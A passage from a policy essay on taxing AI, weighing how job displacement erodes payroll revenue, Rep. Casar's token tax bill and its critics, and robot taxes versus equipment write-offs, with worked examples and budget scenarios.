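If a foreign supplier charges $20,000, the United States loses little revenue beyond the tax that an American supplier and its staff would have paid on that income. It loses much more if the supplier has the market power to charge nearly what the worker cost. Most of the leading AI companies are American, so for now this is a bigger problem for other governments.

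In all four cases Social Security loses $7,440 and Medicare's hospital fund loses $1,740. Corporate and dividend taxes go into the general budget, and Congress would have to pass a law to transfer that money to the two programs. Social Security saves some money later, because people with fewer years of earnings qualify for smaller pensions, but for a 25-year-old those savings are four decades away.

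The example pessimistically assumes that the worker never works again. If the same person takes a job at $45,000, the government loses about $4,100 in payroll and income tax but could still collect the $9,364 from the old employer, which would more than cover the loss. Social Security would still receive $1,860 a year less. Whether displaced workers find new jobs may therefore matter more to the overall budget than how the government taxes the saving. State unemployment programs also generally pay about half the old wage for up to 26 weeks, which could be as much as $15,000 here, more than a year's federal tax from the job.

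### Whether receipts show any erosion yet

Payroll tax receipts don't show a loss of wages. They grew by $63 billion in fiscal 2026. The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025) put them at 5.8% of GDP in fiscal 2025, close to the 50-year average of 6.0%, and the Congressional Research Service's *The FY2027 President's Budget in Historical Context* gives 5.7% for 2026. A drop of a tenth of a point means very little, partly because the Treasury first estimates how employers' payments divide between payroll and income tax, then corrects the split later. Total withholding avoids that problem because it combines the two taxes. It rose 3% between October and April compared with a year earlier, though the tax cuts of 2025 probably slowed its growth.

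Erosion in payroll tax receipts would be surprising, because there is no economy-wide displacement and base pay has barely moved. The young people's jobs that have disappeared from occupations exposed to AI amount to about half a percent of employment. Even if all those workers would have earned average pay and none had found other work, payroll tax receipts would be only about $9 billion lower. Ordinary wage growth adds several times that amount, which would hide the loss. The receipts can therefore rule out a large effect, but not the kind of early damage Etzioni describes.

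Corporate tax is a more immediate concern. Receipts fell by $71 billion in fiscal 2026, during an AI investment boom, and the fall was larger than the rise in payroll tax. The boom probably caused part of the fall, because companies can write off new equipment immediately. If so, some of the revenue will come back when those deductions run out. But the $9,364 in the example assumes that the employer has no such deductions to set against its extra profit, and many companies now do.

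### The debt as the nearer threat

About three weeks before Gates published his essay, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, ran *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*. In it, Gordon and Patel argue that politicians who want to tax AI are worrying about the wrong danger. They consider mass job loss less certain than the damage from federal debt, which is already happening. Net interest cost the government $1.05 trillion in fiscal 2026, more than it spent on defense. That leaves less money to respond to the next recession or pandemic, or to mass job loss if it happens.

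Gordon and Patel also think a special tax on AI can't achieve both of its supporters' goals, slowing AI and raising money, because a tax that sharply reduces the use of AI leaves little to tax. Gates wants his tax to do both, though he asks only for a little slowing. Gordon and Patel would rather tax income from capital more effectively, whatever its source, because they expect most of AI's gains to go to capital.

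The numbers come from *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), in which Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner add four AI scenarios to CBO's 30-year budget projection. They don't say how likely each scenario is. CBO expects federal debt to rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056. The last row of the table is a variant of the fourth scenario.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Fall in number of workers | Who gets the extra income | Debt in 2056 (% of GDP) |
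|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO projection | none | none | | 175 |
| Shared growth | 0.5 points | none | Everyone, in proportion | 136 |
| Unequal growth | 0.5 points | none | Top fifth, as wages and capital income | 126 |
| Jobs lost, new jobs emerge | 0.5 points | 2% | Top fifth, as wages and capital income | about 126 |
| Capital takes the gains | 1 point | 6% | Capital owners in the top fifth | 126 |
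| Same growth, different split | 1 point | 6% | Top fifth, as wages and capital income | 81 |

Debt is lower than CBO projects in every scenario, even those with large job losses, because the economy is bigger. Very little of the improvement comes from tax. In the shared-growth scenario, 30 of the 39 points come from federal spending growing more slowly than the economy, and only 2 from higher revenue. Social Security is one reason spending grows more slowly, since a retiree's pension rises with prices rather than wages. Dynan and colleagues warn that the improvement may be partly illusory, because Congress has usually kept revenue and much of its spending roughly steady as a share of GDP.

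The fourth scenario has twice the growth of the second but ends with the same debt, because the government taxes capital lightly. Dynan and colleagues use an effective rate of about 10% on ordinary returns from new investment, where write-offs are generous, and 28% on income from existing assets and on unusually high profits. They assume half of AI's gains fall into each group and, after allowing for evasion, arrive at 15%. The average federal tax rate for households in the top fifth is 25.9%. At 15%, the $44,590 saving in the example above would yield about $6,700 in tax, less than half of what the job brought in.

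Gordon and Patel slightly misread this result. They write that debt falls most when workers lose their jobs to AI and the gains go to the top, but debt reaches the same 126% in the second scenario, with no job losses and half the growth. The last two rows support their policy better than their summary does. With the same growth and job losses, debt is 45 points of GDP lower when the extra income is taxed at the higher rate.

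The model also includes tax on the new income that AI creates but not the revenue lost when an existing wage turns into profit, as in the worked example. Dynan and colleagues suggest this loss may be small, because displaced workers might be low-paid and owe little income tax. That doesn't describe the $60,000 worker, since taxes took about 22% of what the employer paid. Even so, the omission hardly changes the total. If 6% of all labor income, which is about 60% of GDP, moved from a 22% rate to a 15% rate, revenue would fall by about a quarter of a percent of GDP a year. Phased in over 30 years, this would add about 4 percentage points to debt as a share of GDP, before interest.

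Supporting displaced workers would probably cost more than the lost tax. The Yale Budget Lab projects that debt would reach 118% of GDP in 2035 without an AI productivity surge. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) reports that, if a surge pushes some people out of the labor force, the lab projects debt of 108% of GDP if each of them gets about $5,500 a year, in line with current unemployment benefits, and 112% if each gets $42,000, the average value of retirement benefits. In another working paper, which Bove (2026) covered for Fortune, economists at Brookings and the Federal Reserve estimated that AI could cut deficits by $2.2 trillion by 2036, but that the disruption could cancel more than half of that.

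All three models assume that AI makes the economy grow faster. If companies used it to replace workers without producing much more, people would still lose their jobs, but most of the budget improvement would disappear. Because that improvement is in the general budget, even a good outcome wouldn't fill the Social Security fund without an act of Congress.

### If wages became a small part of the economy

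The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank partly funded by technology companies, doubts that there is a problem to prepare for. ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income* (2026) argues that the tax base would erode only if workers' share of national income fell dramatically and stayed down for years. ITIF thinks this is highly unlikely because people who lose jobs to AI will probably find others.

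ITIF's test is a fair account of what it would take to shrink total wages in a growing economy, but Social Security can lose revenue even if total wages stay the same, because it taxes each person's earnings only up to a limit, $184,500 in 2026. If AI cuts the pay of ten office workers by $15,000 each and adds $150,000 to the salary of an engineer who already earns more than the limit, total wages are unchanged and Social Security loses $18,600 a year. Dynan and colleagues expect payroll tax revenue to fall for this reason when earnings shift toward the highest-paid workers.

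Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, study the extreme case that ITIF considers unlikely. They assume machines that can do essentially all economically valuable work, physical work included. Their model of the economy is a standard one in which output depends on capital K, labor L and the general level of productivity A:

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

Here α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Markets are competitive, so workers receive the rest, and total wages are (1 − α)Y, where Y is output. A tax on wages at rate t raises t(1 − α)Y. At a rate of 25%, the government collects 15% of output when labor's share is 60%, but 2.5% when labor's share is 10%. No tax rate can raise more than labor's share of output, which approaches zero as α approaches one.

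The algebra is correct, but it describes a share, not an amount of money. If output quadrupled while labor's share fell from 60% to 15%, total wages would stay the same, and so would the revenue from taxing them. The government would be short of money only to the extent that its costs grew with the economy, as health care costs tend to. The model also doesn't predict how far or how fast α will rise. Korinek and Lockwood concede that a large displacement of labor is not certain, because people may still want other people to provide some things.

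Their remedy is to tax what people spend. A constant tax on consumption works like a tax on wages combined with a one-time tax on existing wealth, so it reaches people who live off capital without discouraging them from saving. In the $60,000 example, it would collect money when shareholders spent their gains or when customers spent what they had saved through lower prices. Today's taxes collect nothing at first from those customer savings. A consumption tax would miss profits that a foreign supplier spent abroad, but the model leaves out this problem because its economy has no foreigners. The tax also falls on retirees and people who have lost their jobs, so in the model everybody receives an equal cash payment to compensate.

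Korinek and Lockwood also consider a more speculative stage, in which AI systems use a growing share of resources for their own purposes and human spending is too small to tax. In a simple version of that problem, the best annual tax on the systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, around 4%. Today's tax receipts provide no evidence about this stage, and Congress doesn't need to settle how to tax it to deal with displacement in the next decade.

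A consumption tax would be harder to use for Social Security than for the rest of the budget. Americans tend to see their pensions as earned by paying in, and Dynan and colleagues think this gives the program political protection that other benefits lack. They warn that replacing a large part of the payroll tax with general revenue would undermine that protection. If wages shrank, Congress could use general revenue to keep paying pensions, but retirees might then have to defend them against other spending every year.

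## The token tax

Etzioni rejects the token tax more firmly than anything else in Gates's essay. He argues that tokens don't measure lost jobs, that their price keeps falling, and that people can avoid the tax by using foreign models or running models on their own devices. The seriousness of these objections depends on the tax's design, which Gates doesn't specify. Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, had introduced a bill with a fairly detailed design almost three weeks before the essay appeared.

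### How the tax would work

An API lets a business's software send requests to a model and get answers back. The AI company bills the business for the tokens the model reads and writes, and a token tax would add a charge to that bill. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) defines the tax as a surcharge on model use at the point of sale.

AI providers would send the tax to the government, but they could pass the cost on to customers by raising prices. Casar (2026), in *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, wrote that providers should pay the tax and consumers should not, but Congress can't easily prevent those price increases. Gates's version depends on them, because a tax that the provider absorbs gives an employer no reason to keep a worker.

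The two ways of charging raise revenue differently:

- Fixed charge: revenue = charge per token × number of tokens
- Percentage: revenue = rate × price per token × number of tokens

The entrepreneur Mark Cuban has suggested a fixed charge of less than 50 cents per million tokens, according to the Substack newsletter writer ranbeer. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, prefers a percentage. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that Weinberg's company is willing to pay 10%.

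A fixed charge per token needs a legal definition of a token, which is hard to write. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*, the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, asks how anyone can identify one token when digital things can be divided and rearranged endlessly. AI companies already split text differently, so the same sentence can contain more tokens in one model than in another. If a company redesigned its system so that each token covered twice as much text, it would halve its tax while doing the same work. A percentage tax mostly avoids this problem, because the company would have to double its price per token to earn as much as before, and would then owe the same tax.

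Politicians also disagree about which uses to tax. Mallory McMorrow, a Democratic state senator in Michigan, wants a token tax only on commercial uses, to pay for apprenticeships, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). In September, Sen. Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced a bill that would tax AI usage according to the data it generates, along with digital advertising revenue and AI companies' "excess profits". Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) reported that the bill had no co-sponsors, and Kelly's office did not immediately say how much it expected the bill to raise.

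### Casar's bill

The AI Tax and Work Protection Act would charge AI companies a percentage. PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary from a service that tracks legislation, says it would cover certain companies that develop, sell access to or modify large foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Each company would calculate two amounts and pay the larger:

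- 2% of the fair market value of the tokens it processes
- 3% of what customers pay it for AI services, plus the value of certain transactions with related companies

Suppose a company sells $100 million of AI services and processes tokens worth the same amount. It would owe $3 million. If it also ran a free chatbot that raised the total value of the tokens it processed to $200 million, it would owe $4 million. The token measure applies once the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue, so it would mostly affect companies that give AI away or sell it cheaply.

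Casar has a different reason for using two measures. In a New York Times interview that TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax* reproduces, he says the revenue measure is meant to stop companies from "rapidly changing the definition of a token". That was a real danger under his May 2026 plan, which would have counted tokens and computing power, but it matters less under the August bill, which taxes the tokens' value.

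The starting rates apply while U-4 is at or below 5%. U-4 counts the officially unemployed plus people who have stopped looking for work because they think there is none for them. Above 5%, both tax rates rise with unemployment. Official unemployment was 4% in November 2026, and U-4 is normally only a few tenths of a point higher, so companies would start at the lowest rates.

This trigger is poorly suited to the problem Gates and Etzioni describe. Young people who settle for work in less exposed occupations count as employed, and the jobs lost in exposed occupations are too few to move the national rate much. The tax could stay at its minimum while young workers kept falling behind. An ordinary recession would raise the tax even if AI had nothing to do with the layoffs.

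All the revenue would go to a new Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department, modeled on the Works Progress Administration that employed millions of Americans in the 1930s. The agency would give grants to states, local governments, tribes, schools and nonprofits to hire people in 17 areas, including child care, health and housing. The jobs would have to be full-time, with health insurance and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Up to 20% of the money each year could go to training, though Casar told the Times that training alone would be an inadequate response to mass unemployment.

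At the starting rate, every $100 billion of taxable AI sales would bring in $3 billion. That would pay for 40,000 jobs if each cost $75,000 a year, including benefits and administration. The $3 billion would also be less than 0.2% of what payroll taxes raised in fiscal 2026. Casar means the tax to be small until unemployment rises. At this size, it would fund a trial of his jobs program but could not come close to replacing the payroll taxes that fund Social Security.

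The bill has not advanced. U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), the official record, shows that Casar introduced it on August 6 with Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Sara Jacobs of California, and that the House referred it to the Education and Workforce Committee and the Ways and Means Committee. Ro Khanna of California joined them on August 20. All four are Democrats. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it passes before then.

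### Tokens used and jobs lost

Etzioni argues that tokens measure effort, not job displacement. He compares a high school class that uses an AI tutor for calculus with a model that replaces a 40-person call center. He says the class uses tokens continuously while the call center model might need relatively few, so the tax would fall hardest on tutoring, the use Gates wants to protect.

He is probably wrong that the class would use more tokens than the call center. Thirty students using the tutor for an hour on each of 180 school days would spend 5,400 hours a year with it. Forty call center workers who talk to customers for six hours a day, 240 days a year, spend 57,600 hours. The class would use more tokens only if an hour of calculus took over ten times as many as an hour of customer service. That's possible, because models can use a lot of tokens reasoning through a math problem.

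Etzioni's principle does not depend on the example. The call center would owe the same token tax if it kept all 40 workers and used the same amount of AI to help them. The AI company that sends in the tax usually doesn't know whether the workers were replaced or kept. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists the token tax among taxes that AI companies and their business customers would pay, and puts robot taxes and layoff taxes in a separate group that employers would pay. An employer knows whom it has dismissed, though it may not know whom it would have hired without AI.

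The tax also bears little relation to what a lost job costs the government. When a $20,000 AI service replaces the $60,000 worker, the government loses $9,180 a year in payroll tax. Casar's 3% tax would bring in $600. If the supplier passed all of it on, the employer would deduct the extra cost and pay $126 less in corporate tax, so the Treasury would gain $474. The rate would have to be about 46% to match the lost payroll tax, before counting that deduction.

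The $600 tax would not save this job either, because the employer would still come out almost $44,000 ahead. A 3% tax changes the decision only where AI is slightly cheaper than a person. It would therefore barely slow the move away from human labor, which Gates wanted to slow only "a little".

Gates wants the tax to spare uses such as making medicine and education cheaper, so he anticipated cases like the calculus class. Schools are easy to exempt, since states already let schools and charities buy many things without sales tax, and an AI company could apply an exemption to a customer's whole account. Casar's bill excludes some research and nonprofit uses, and in May he suggested charging big corporations more than individual users.

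But exempting certain customers would not account for how they use the models. A hospital might use the same account to read scans and to replace its billing clerks, while a commercial tutoring company would pay tax on lessons identical to those in an exempt school. To separate good uses from bad ones, somebody would have to examine what people ask the models to do. Anthropic's index already separates delegated tasks from collaborative ones, well enough for research. But customers who owed tax on delegated tasks would soon learn to phrase them as collaboration, and few would want the government checking their requests.

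Even perfect enforcement wouldn't resolve a conflict in the exemptions Gates wants. He expects AI to take over patient triage, which would make medicine cheaper partly by reducing the work people do, and an exemption for medicine would cover that use too. The same use of AI can be socially valuable and eliminate someone's job, and Gates doesn't say which effect should determine the tax.

Some economists would exempt almost the opposite set of uses. Korinek and Lockwood's model of taxation without wages favors taxing consumption, and in an article for Brookings they say that governments should distinguish AI services for final users from productive investment. Korinek has an unpaid position on the Economic Advisory Council of Anthropic, which had no input into the article. In an example on TaxProf Blog that follows the same reasoning, the government would tax someone who uses ChatGPT to write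 a love letter, but not someone who uses it to build an advertising campaign. Businesses could then use as much AI as was profitable, and the government would tax the profits.

That would be a less wasteful way to raise money, but it would not slow the replacement of workers, because personal uses such as writing a love letter don't replace anyone's job. McMorrow's tax on commercial use would slow that replacement but be a more wasteful way to raise money. Gates wants one tax to slow automation and raise revenue, but the two aims require taxing different customers.

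Casar replies to the economists that a company's profits may have nothing to do with AI, whereas his tax would grow as companies used more AI. He also argues that employers could dismiss workers before AI companies made any profit to tax. Ramzanali supports part of this, reporting that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. But the employer may be profitable even if its AI supplier isn't. In the $60,000 example, corporate tax on the employer's saving raises up to $9,364, over fifteen times as much as Casar's tax.

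### What falling prices would do to the revenue

Etzioni bases his second objection on figures from Stanford's AI Index, an annual report on the field. The price of output as good as that of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. He concludes that a token tax would tie the safety net to a number that falls every year while displacement rises. How falling prices affect revenue depends on whether the tax is a fixed charge per token or a percentage of the price.

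| | November 2022 | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $20.00 | $0.07 |
| A $1 charge as a share of the price | 5% | about 1,400% |
| Price including the $1 charge | $21.00 | $1.07 |
| Revenue per million tokens from a 3% tax | 60 cents | 0.2 cents |

With a fixed charge, the government collects $1 on every million tokens whether they cost $20 or 7 cents. But the charge could become so large relative to the price that people might stop buying. With the $1 charge, the price to customers would have fallen about 20-fold over the two years instead of 286-fold, so most of the benefit of cheaper AI would have disappeared.

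A fixed charge would also raise the price of cheap models by the largest percentage, adding about 1,400% to the price of a 7-cent model and 10% to that of a $10 model. A school would probably run its calculus tutor on a cheap model, while a law firm replacing junior staff might pay for the best one available. This is a better argument than Etzioni's own that a token tax would hurt the uses Gates wants to protect. Congress could keep cutting the charge as prices fell, but it might as well tax a percentage of the price instead.

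Etzioni is right that a percentage tax raises less revenue from each token as the price falls. Total revenue, however, falls only if use grows more slowly than the price drops. To keep revenue level between those two dates, customers would have had to buy 286 times as many tokens, multiplying their use by about 19 every year. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, gives an even faster decline in prices, roughly 200-fold a year for two years.

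But the AI Index series holds quality fixed at the level of a 2022 model, and its data end more than two years ago. Many businesses have moved to better, more expensive models, and models that reason at length or work for hours as agents use many more tokens per task. AI companies' total sales have grown enormously since November 2022, so a percentage tax on those sales would have raised more money each year despite the fall in prices.

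The revenue from a percentage tax depends heavily on the mix of models customers use. Ranbeer's newsletter estimates that customers were using about 1.5 quadrillion tokens a month through APIs in late 2025, or 18 quadrillion a year at that pace. If every million tokens cost 7 cents, a 3% tax would raise $38 million a year. If they cost an average of $5, it would raise $2.7 billion. Cuban's charge of 50 cents per million tokens would raise $9 billion in either case if nobody reacted, but customers paying 7 cents certainly would. The estimate doesn't separate American customers from foreign ones, so an American tax would presumably reach only part of this market.

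Falling prices do more damage to the revenue that a percentage token tax raises from each lost job. Suppose the AI service that replaces the $60,000 worker drops from $20,000 a year to $2,000. Casar's 3% tax now brings in $60 instead of $600, while Social Security and Medicare still lose $9,180. If the employer keeps the saving, its extra profit rises to $62,590 and the corporate tax on it rises from $9,364 to $13,144. Etzioni's conclusion is wrong about total revenue so far, but right that the token tax's revenue could lag badly behind job displacement.

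Casar would raise the rate when the program needs more money. He points to the Universal Service Fund, which charges telephone companies a fee to subsidize service for low-income households and adjusts the fee every quarter. The comparison is less encouraging than he suggests, because the phone revenue subject to the fee has shrunk over the years and the rate has climbed from under 6% in 2000 to more than 30%. In the example above, the token tax would also need a rate of 30% to get back to $600.

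### Foreign models and models on a laptop

Etzioni's last objection is that the government can't collect the tax. He writes that models now run on laptops and phones, and on servers in countries that won't cooperate, so the tax would fall on users of American APIs and would make Chinese models look cheaper. Sen. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, made a similar argument, telling Roll Call that if the United States taxes AI, "it goes elsewhere".

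A tax based on the customer's location avoids part of this problem. The European Union charges value-added tax (VAT), a sales tax that businesses collect at each stage of production, on digital services according to where the customer is. A Californian company that sells a streaming subscription to someone in Paris has to charge French VAT and pass it on to the tax authorities. If the customer is a business, the business generally reports the tax itself. Under the same rule, a Chinese company selling AI to a customer in Ohio would owe the same American token tax as OpenAI. Irwin and colleagues count this among the main advantages of a token tax, since it taxes AI where people use it, regardless of where the servers are.

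Etzioni's objection is stronger against a tax on computing power, which some economists prefer. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes such a tax, reports that the Nobel-winning economist Simon Johnson has called it a sensible way to slow automation. Ostertag (2026), in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, argues that it would drive investment abroad. If the tax depends on where the computers are, a company can avoid it by building its next data center in Canada and still serve customers in Ohio. Moving the data center wouldn't avoid a tax that depends on where the customers are.

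The comparison with VAT is limited because businesses normally reclaim the VAT they pay on their supplies, so the final consumer bears it. A token tax with the same refund would not change the price of replacing a worker with AI. Without the refund, the tax can be charged at more than one stage. A start-up that buys access to a model and sells a legal assistant built on it might pay tax on the tokens it buys and again on the product it sells, while a larger company that built both the model and the assistant might pay once.

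Even a tax based on the customer's location would miss AI that nobody sells. Developers of open-weight models, including Chinese ones, publish the files needed to run them, so a business can download a model and use it on its own computers. The business gets no invoice for tokens, and a laptop may keep no record of them. If the business rents servers, the government could tax the rent, but that would tax all rented computing power, including for companies that don't use AI.

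Casar has tried to cover this case in his bill, which would tax a company that deployed an open-weight model and used it to reduce workforce costs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). This comes closer than the rest of the bill to taxing displacement directly, but it would be very hard to enforce. A company that dismissed 40 people and installed a model the next day might be caught, but one that stopped hiring trainees could say it didn't need any. Payroll records suggest that most of the harm to young workers has come through reduced hiring.

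Companies could also import the finished work. An American insurer might hire a firm abroad to process its claims, and that firm might do it with AI. The insurer would owe no token tax because it would be buying claims processing, not tokens. The remaining claims-processing jobs would also move overseas.

VAT handles these cases somewhat better because tax authorities don't need to detect AI use to collect it. If a company in a country with VAT designs furniture using a free model on a laptop, the tax still applies when a customer buys it. Holtz-Eakin argues more broadly that AI hasn't made it impossible to tax income and consumption. But the United States has no VAT, and a general consumption tax would not encourage employers to keep workers.

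How much business would escape depends on the rate. On the $20,000 AI service, Casar's tax comes to $600, which seems too little to persuade many companies to change suppliers, retrain staff and take on the legal risk of keeping customer data on a Chinese server. A $1 charge on 7-cent tokens would give them a much stronger reason to download an open-weight model. Because the bill's rates rise with unemployment, the incentive to avoid the tax would be strongest when the jobs program most needed the money.

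On China, Casar replies that he isn't interested in "a race to the bottom" that leaves workers in both countries worse off. He also sees slower adoption by big companies as a benefit because it gives workers time to adapt. This is a reasonable answer to people who worry that a tax would slow American AI, but it doesn't address Etzioni's complaint about collection. If a company replaces its staff with an untaxed Chinese model, the tax saves no jobs there and raises no revenue from it.

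### Brookings and Jensen Huang

By October 2026 there were enough proposals to tax AI for Elena Patel and Aparna Mathur to publish a survey of them, *Taxing artificial intelligence* (Brookings, 2026). Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Patel and Tracy Gordon had already warned in August that a tax specifically on AI might not raise enough to deal with the national debt.

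They are clearly right about the debt. The $3 billion that Casar's tax would raise from $100 billion of sales is about 0.15% of last year's federal deficit. But Casar is trying to pay for jobs, not reduce the debt, and a small tax can be worthwhile if its purpose is small. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, point out that taxes on AI could also fund the agencies that regulate it. Three billion dollars would add very little to Social Security's funding, but it is several times the annual budget of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the regulators Etzioni wants to rely on. Faivre and Cen also say that a tax should match the harm it is meant to address, and by that standard a token tax is better suited to funding AI regulation than to addressing job loss.

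Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees with Gates about how much AI will harm employment. He predicted in an interview that AI would be "a net job creator" (Pringle, 2026, *‘I’m in favor of taxes,’ says Nvidia’s Jensen Huang*). He reasons that most companies want to grow, so when AI makes them more productive and profitable, they invest more and hire more people. He expects many of the new jobs to be in skilled trades, as the country builds data centers and brings back manufacturing. He accepts that AI will disrupt many jobs and that the people affected will need support, and he says he is "perfectly fine" with proposals to tax the very rich more.

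Huang sells the chips that process the tokens, so he has a financial interest in the outcome. His argument relies on demand growing fast enough to absorb the workers, which Gates expects in only a few fields, such as software engineering. Total employment could rise as Huang predicts while young people in exposed occupations continued to lose out. Some workers also couldn't take the new jobs, such as a customer service worker in Ohio who can't move to Texas or retrain to wire a data center there.

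Supporters of Casar's bill say it allows for the possibility that Huang is right. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University, says in the press release from Casar's office that the tax will raise little revenue if Silicon Valley is wrong about AI replacing millions of jobs. In that case the rate would stay at its minimum, but revenue could still be high because the bill taxes sales of AI whether or not anyone loses a job. If Huang's boom arrived, the government could collect billions of dollars for a jobs program when few people needed one.

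## The robot tax and equal taxation of workers and machines

Etzioni supports a robot tax because an employer pays payroll tax on a worker every year but writes off a robot in the first year. Employers deduct wages just as quickly, though, so only the payroll tax puts the worker at a disadvantage. If Congress slowed the write-off, it would leave the payroll tax in place and partly offset it by penalizing machines.

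### How Gates's proposal has changed

Gates first argued for a robot tax in the 2017 interview that Delaney reported. His example was a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work and pays income tax and Social Security tax on it. *Bill Gates Says Robots Should Be Taxed Like Workers* (Morris, 2017) quotes him as saying that if a robot does the same work, "you'd think that we'd tax the robot at a similar level". At 2026 rates, a single worker earning that wage and the employer together owe about $11,500 a year in federal income and payroll tax, so a similar tax on the robot would be large.

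Colvin and Derousseau (2017), in *Bill Gates Proposes a Robot Tax*, called the idea "obviously loony" as tax policy. The replaced worker's wage is an odd basis for the tax, since a company buys a robot only when the robot can do the work for less. It is also hard to choose a wage when one robot takes over some of the tasks of several people, or when a new factory uses robots from the start.

In his August 2026 essay, Gates no longer asked for robots to be taxed as much as workers. He compared only the payroll tax on workers with the write-off for machines, which made his position look close to Etzioni's. On December 4 he sent Congress an open letter with a seven-point agenda for its first 100 days. *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority* (Fried, 2026) reports that the letter recommends changing tax laws to favor human employment over automation. *Bill Gates hands Congress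 7-step AI plan* (Marsano, 2026) is more cautious and says Gates wants lawmakers to consider such a change. Either way, he now goes beyond the equal treatment that Etzioni wants.

### What companies can write off

The IRS (2026) explains that businesses ordinarily have to deduct the cost of equipment over several years. The 2017 tax law temporarily let them deduct the whole cost immediately. From 2023, the share they could deduct immediately fell by 20 percentage points a year. It was down to 40% in 2025 and would have reached zero after 2026, according to a longer IRS notice. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which Congress passed in July 2025, permanently restored the 100% deduction for equipment that companies acquire after January 19, 2025. Without that law, Etzioni's sentence about robots would have been mostly wrong when he wrote it.

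The table follows Parks's summary in *The OBBBA Improved the Treatment of Investment*, written for the Tax Foundation, a think tank that favors low taxes on investment.

| What the company pays for | When it can deduct the cost |
|---|---|
| Equipment and machinery with a tax life of 20 years or less, including robots | All in the first year |
| Computer software | All in the first year |
| Research in the United States, including software development | All in the first year |
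| Research abroad | Over 15 years |
| A new factory | All in the first year, if construction starts by the end of 2028 |
| Offices and most other commercial buildings | Over 39 years |

Smaller businesses have a separate allowance of up to $2.5 million a year, which also covers some parts of buildings. The allowance shrinks once they buy more than $4 million of eligible assets. All these deductions help only businesses with taxable profits. A nonprofit hospital gains nothing from writing off a robot, though it still owes payroll tax on its nurses.

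### The employer's sums

This example compares the earlier worker on $60,000 with a hypothetical robot that costs $60,000 and could do the same work for a year. The employer pays corporate tax at 21%, so every dollar it deducts saves 21 cents. The last column shows the cost if Congress went back to the ordinary schedule for equipment in the five-year class, which spreads the deduction over six tax years (20%, 32%, 19.2%, 11.52%, 11.52% and 5.76%). In that column, a dollar of tax saved next year counts for 6% less than a dollar saved now.

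| | Worker | Robot, immediate write-off | Robot, ordinary schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage or price | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Employer's payroll tax | $4,590 | none | none |
| Tax saved by deducting the cost | $13,564 | $12,600 | $11,388 |
| Cost after tax | $51,026 | $47,400 | $48,612 |

With the immediate write-off, the worker costs $3,626 more than the robot. The entire difference is the $4,590 payroll tax, less the 21% the employer saves by deducting it. The write-off lowers the robot's cost by 21%, just as deducting wages lowers the worker's.

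A company pays for a robot at the start and for a worker as the work is done, and it deducts each expense when it pays. The "every year" in Etzioni's sentence presumably sounds so unfair because most robots last longer than a year. But if a robot lasted five years and cost as much as five years of wages, after allowing for interest, the worker would still be 7.65% more expensive.

The write-off is worth about $1,200 on this robot compared with the ordinary schedule. Parks gives a larger figure. In his example, the deduction for a $1,000 machine loses about 18% of its real value over six years, which adds 3.8% to the machine's cost. For this robot, that would be about $2,300. His figure fits equal annual deductions that begin a year after the purchase, but the actual schedule lets companies deduct more than half the cost in the first two years. Even on his numbers, the worker would cost about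 $1,350 more than the robot. Slower write-offs would therefore offset between a third and two-thirds of the payroll tax, because companies would have to wait to deduct machines but not wages.

The $3,626 probably overstates the disadvantage. Payroll tax earns the worker a pension and hospital insurance in old age, and someone who values those benefits may accept a lower wage in return. The price of an American-made robot also includes payroll tax on the people who built it. If $30,000 of the price went to their wages, their employer would have paid $2,295 in payroll tax, half the tax on the worker. The price of an imported robot includes no American payroll tax.

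### Tax rates on labor and capital

Payroll tax is only part of the tax on wages, and an employer's costs don't show the tax a robot's owner pays on its earnings. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo compared the total taxes on labor and capital in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), which Ramzanali cites as evidence that current law taxes capital more lightly. They estimated an effective tax rate of 25.5% to 33.5% on labor. The rate on equipment and software was about 10% in the 2010s and about 5% after the 2017 tax law. The 2025 law restored the write-off that helped lower the rate to 5%, so today's rate is probably closer to 5% than to 10%.

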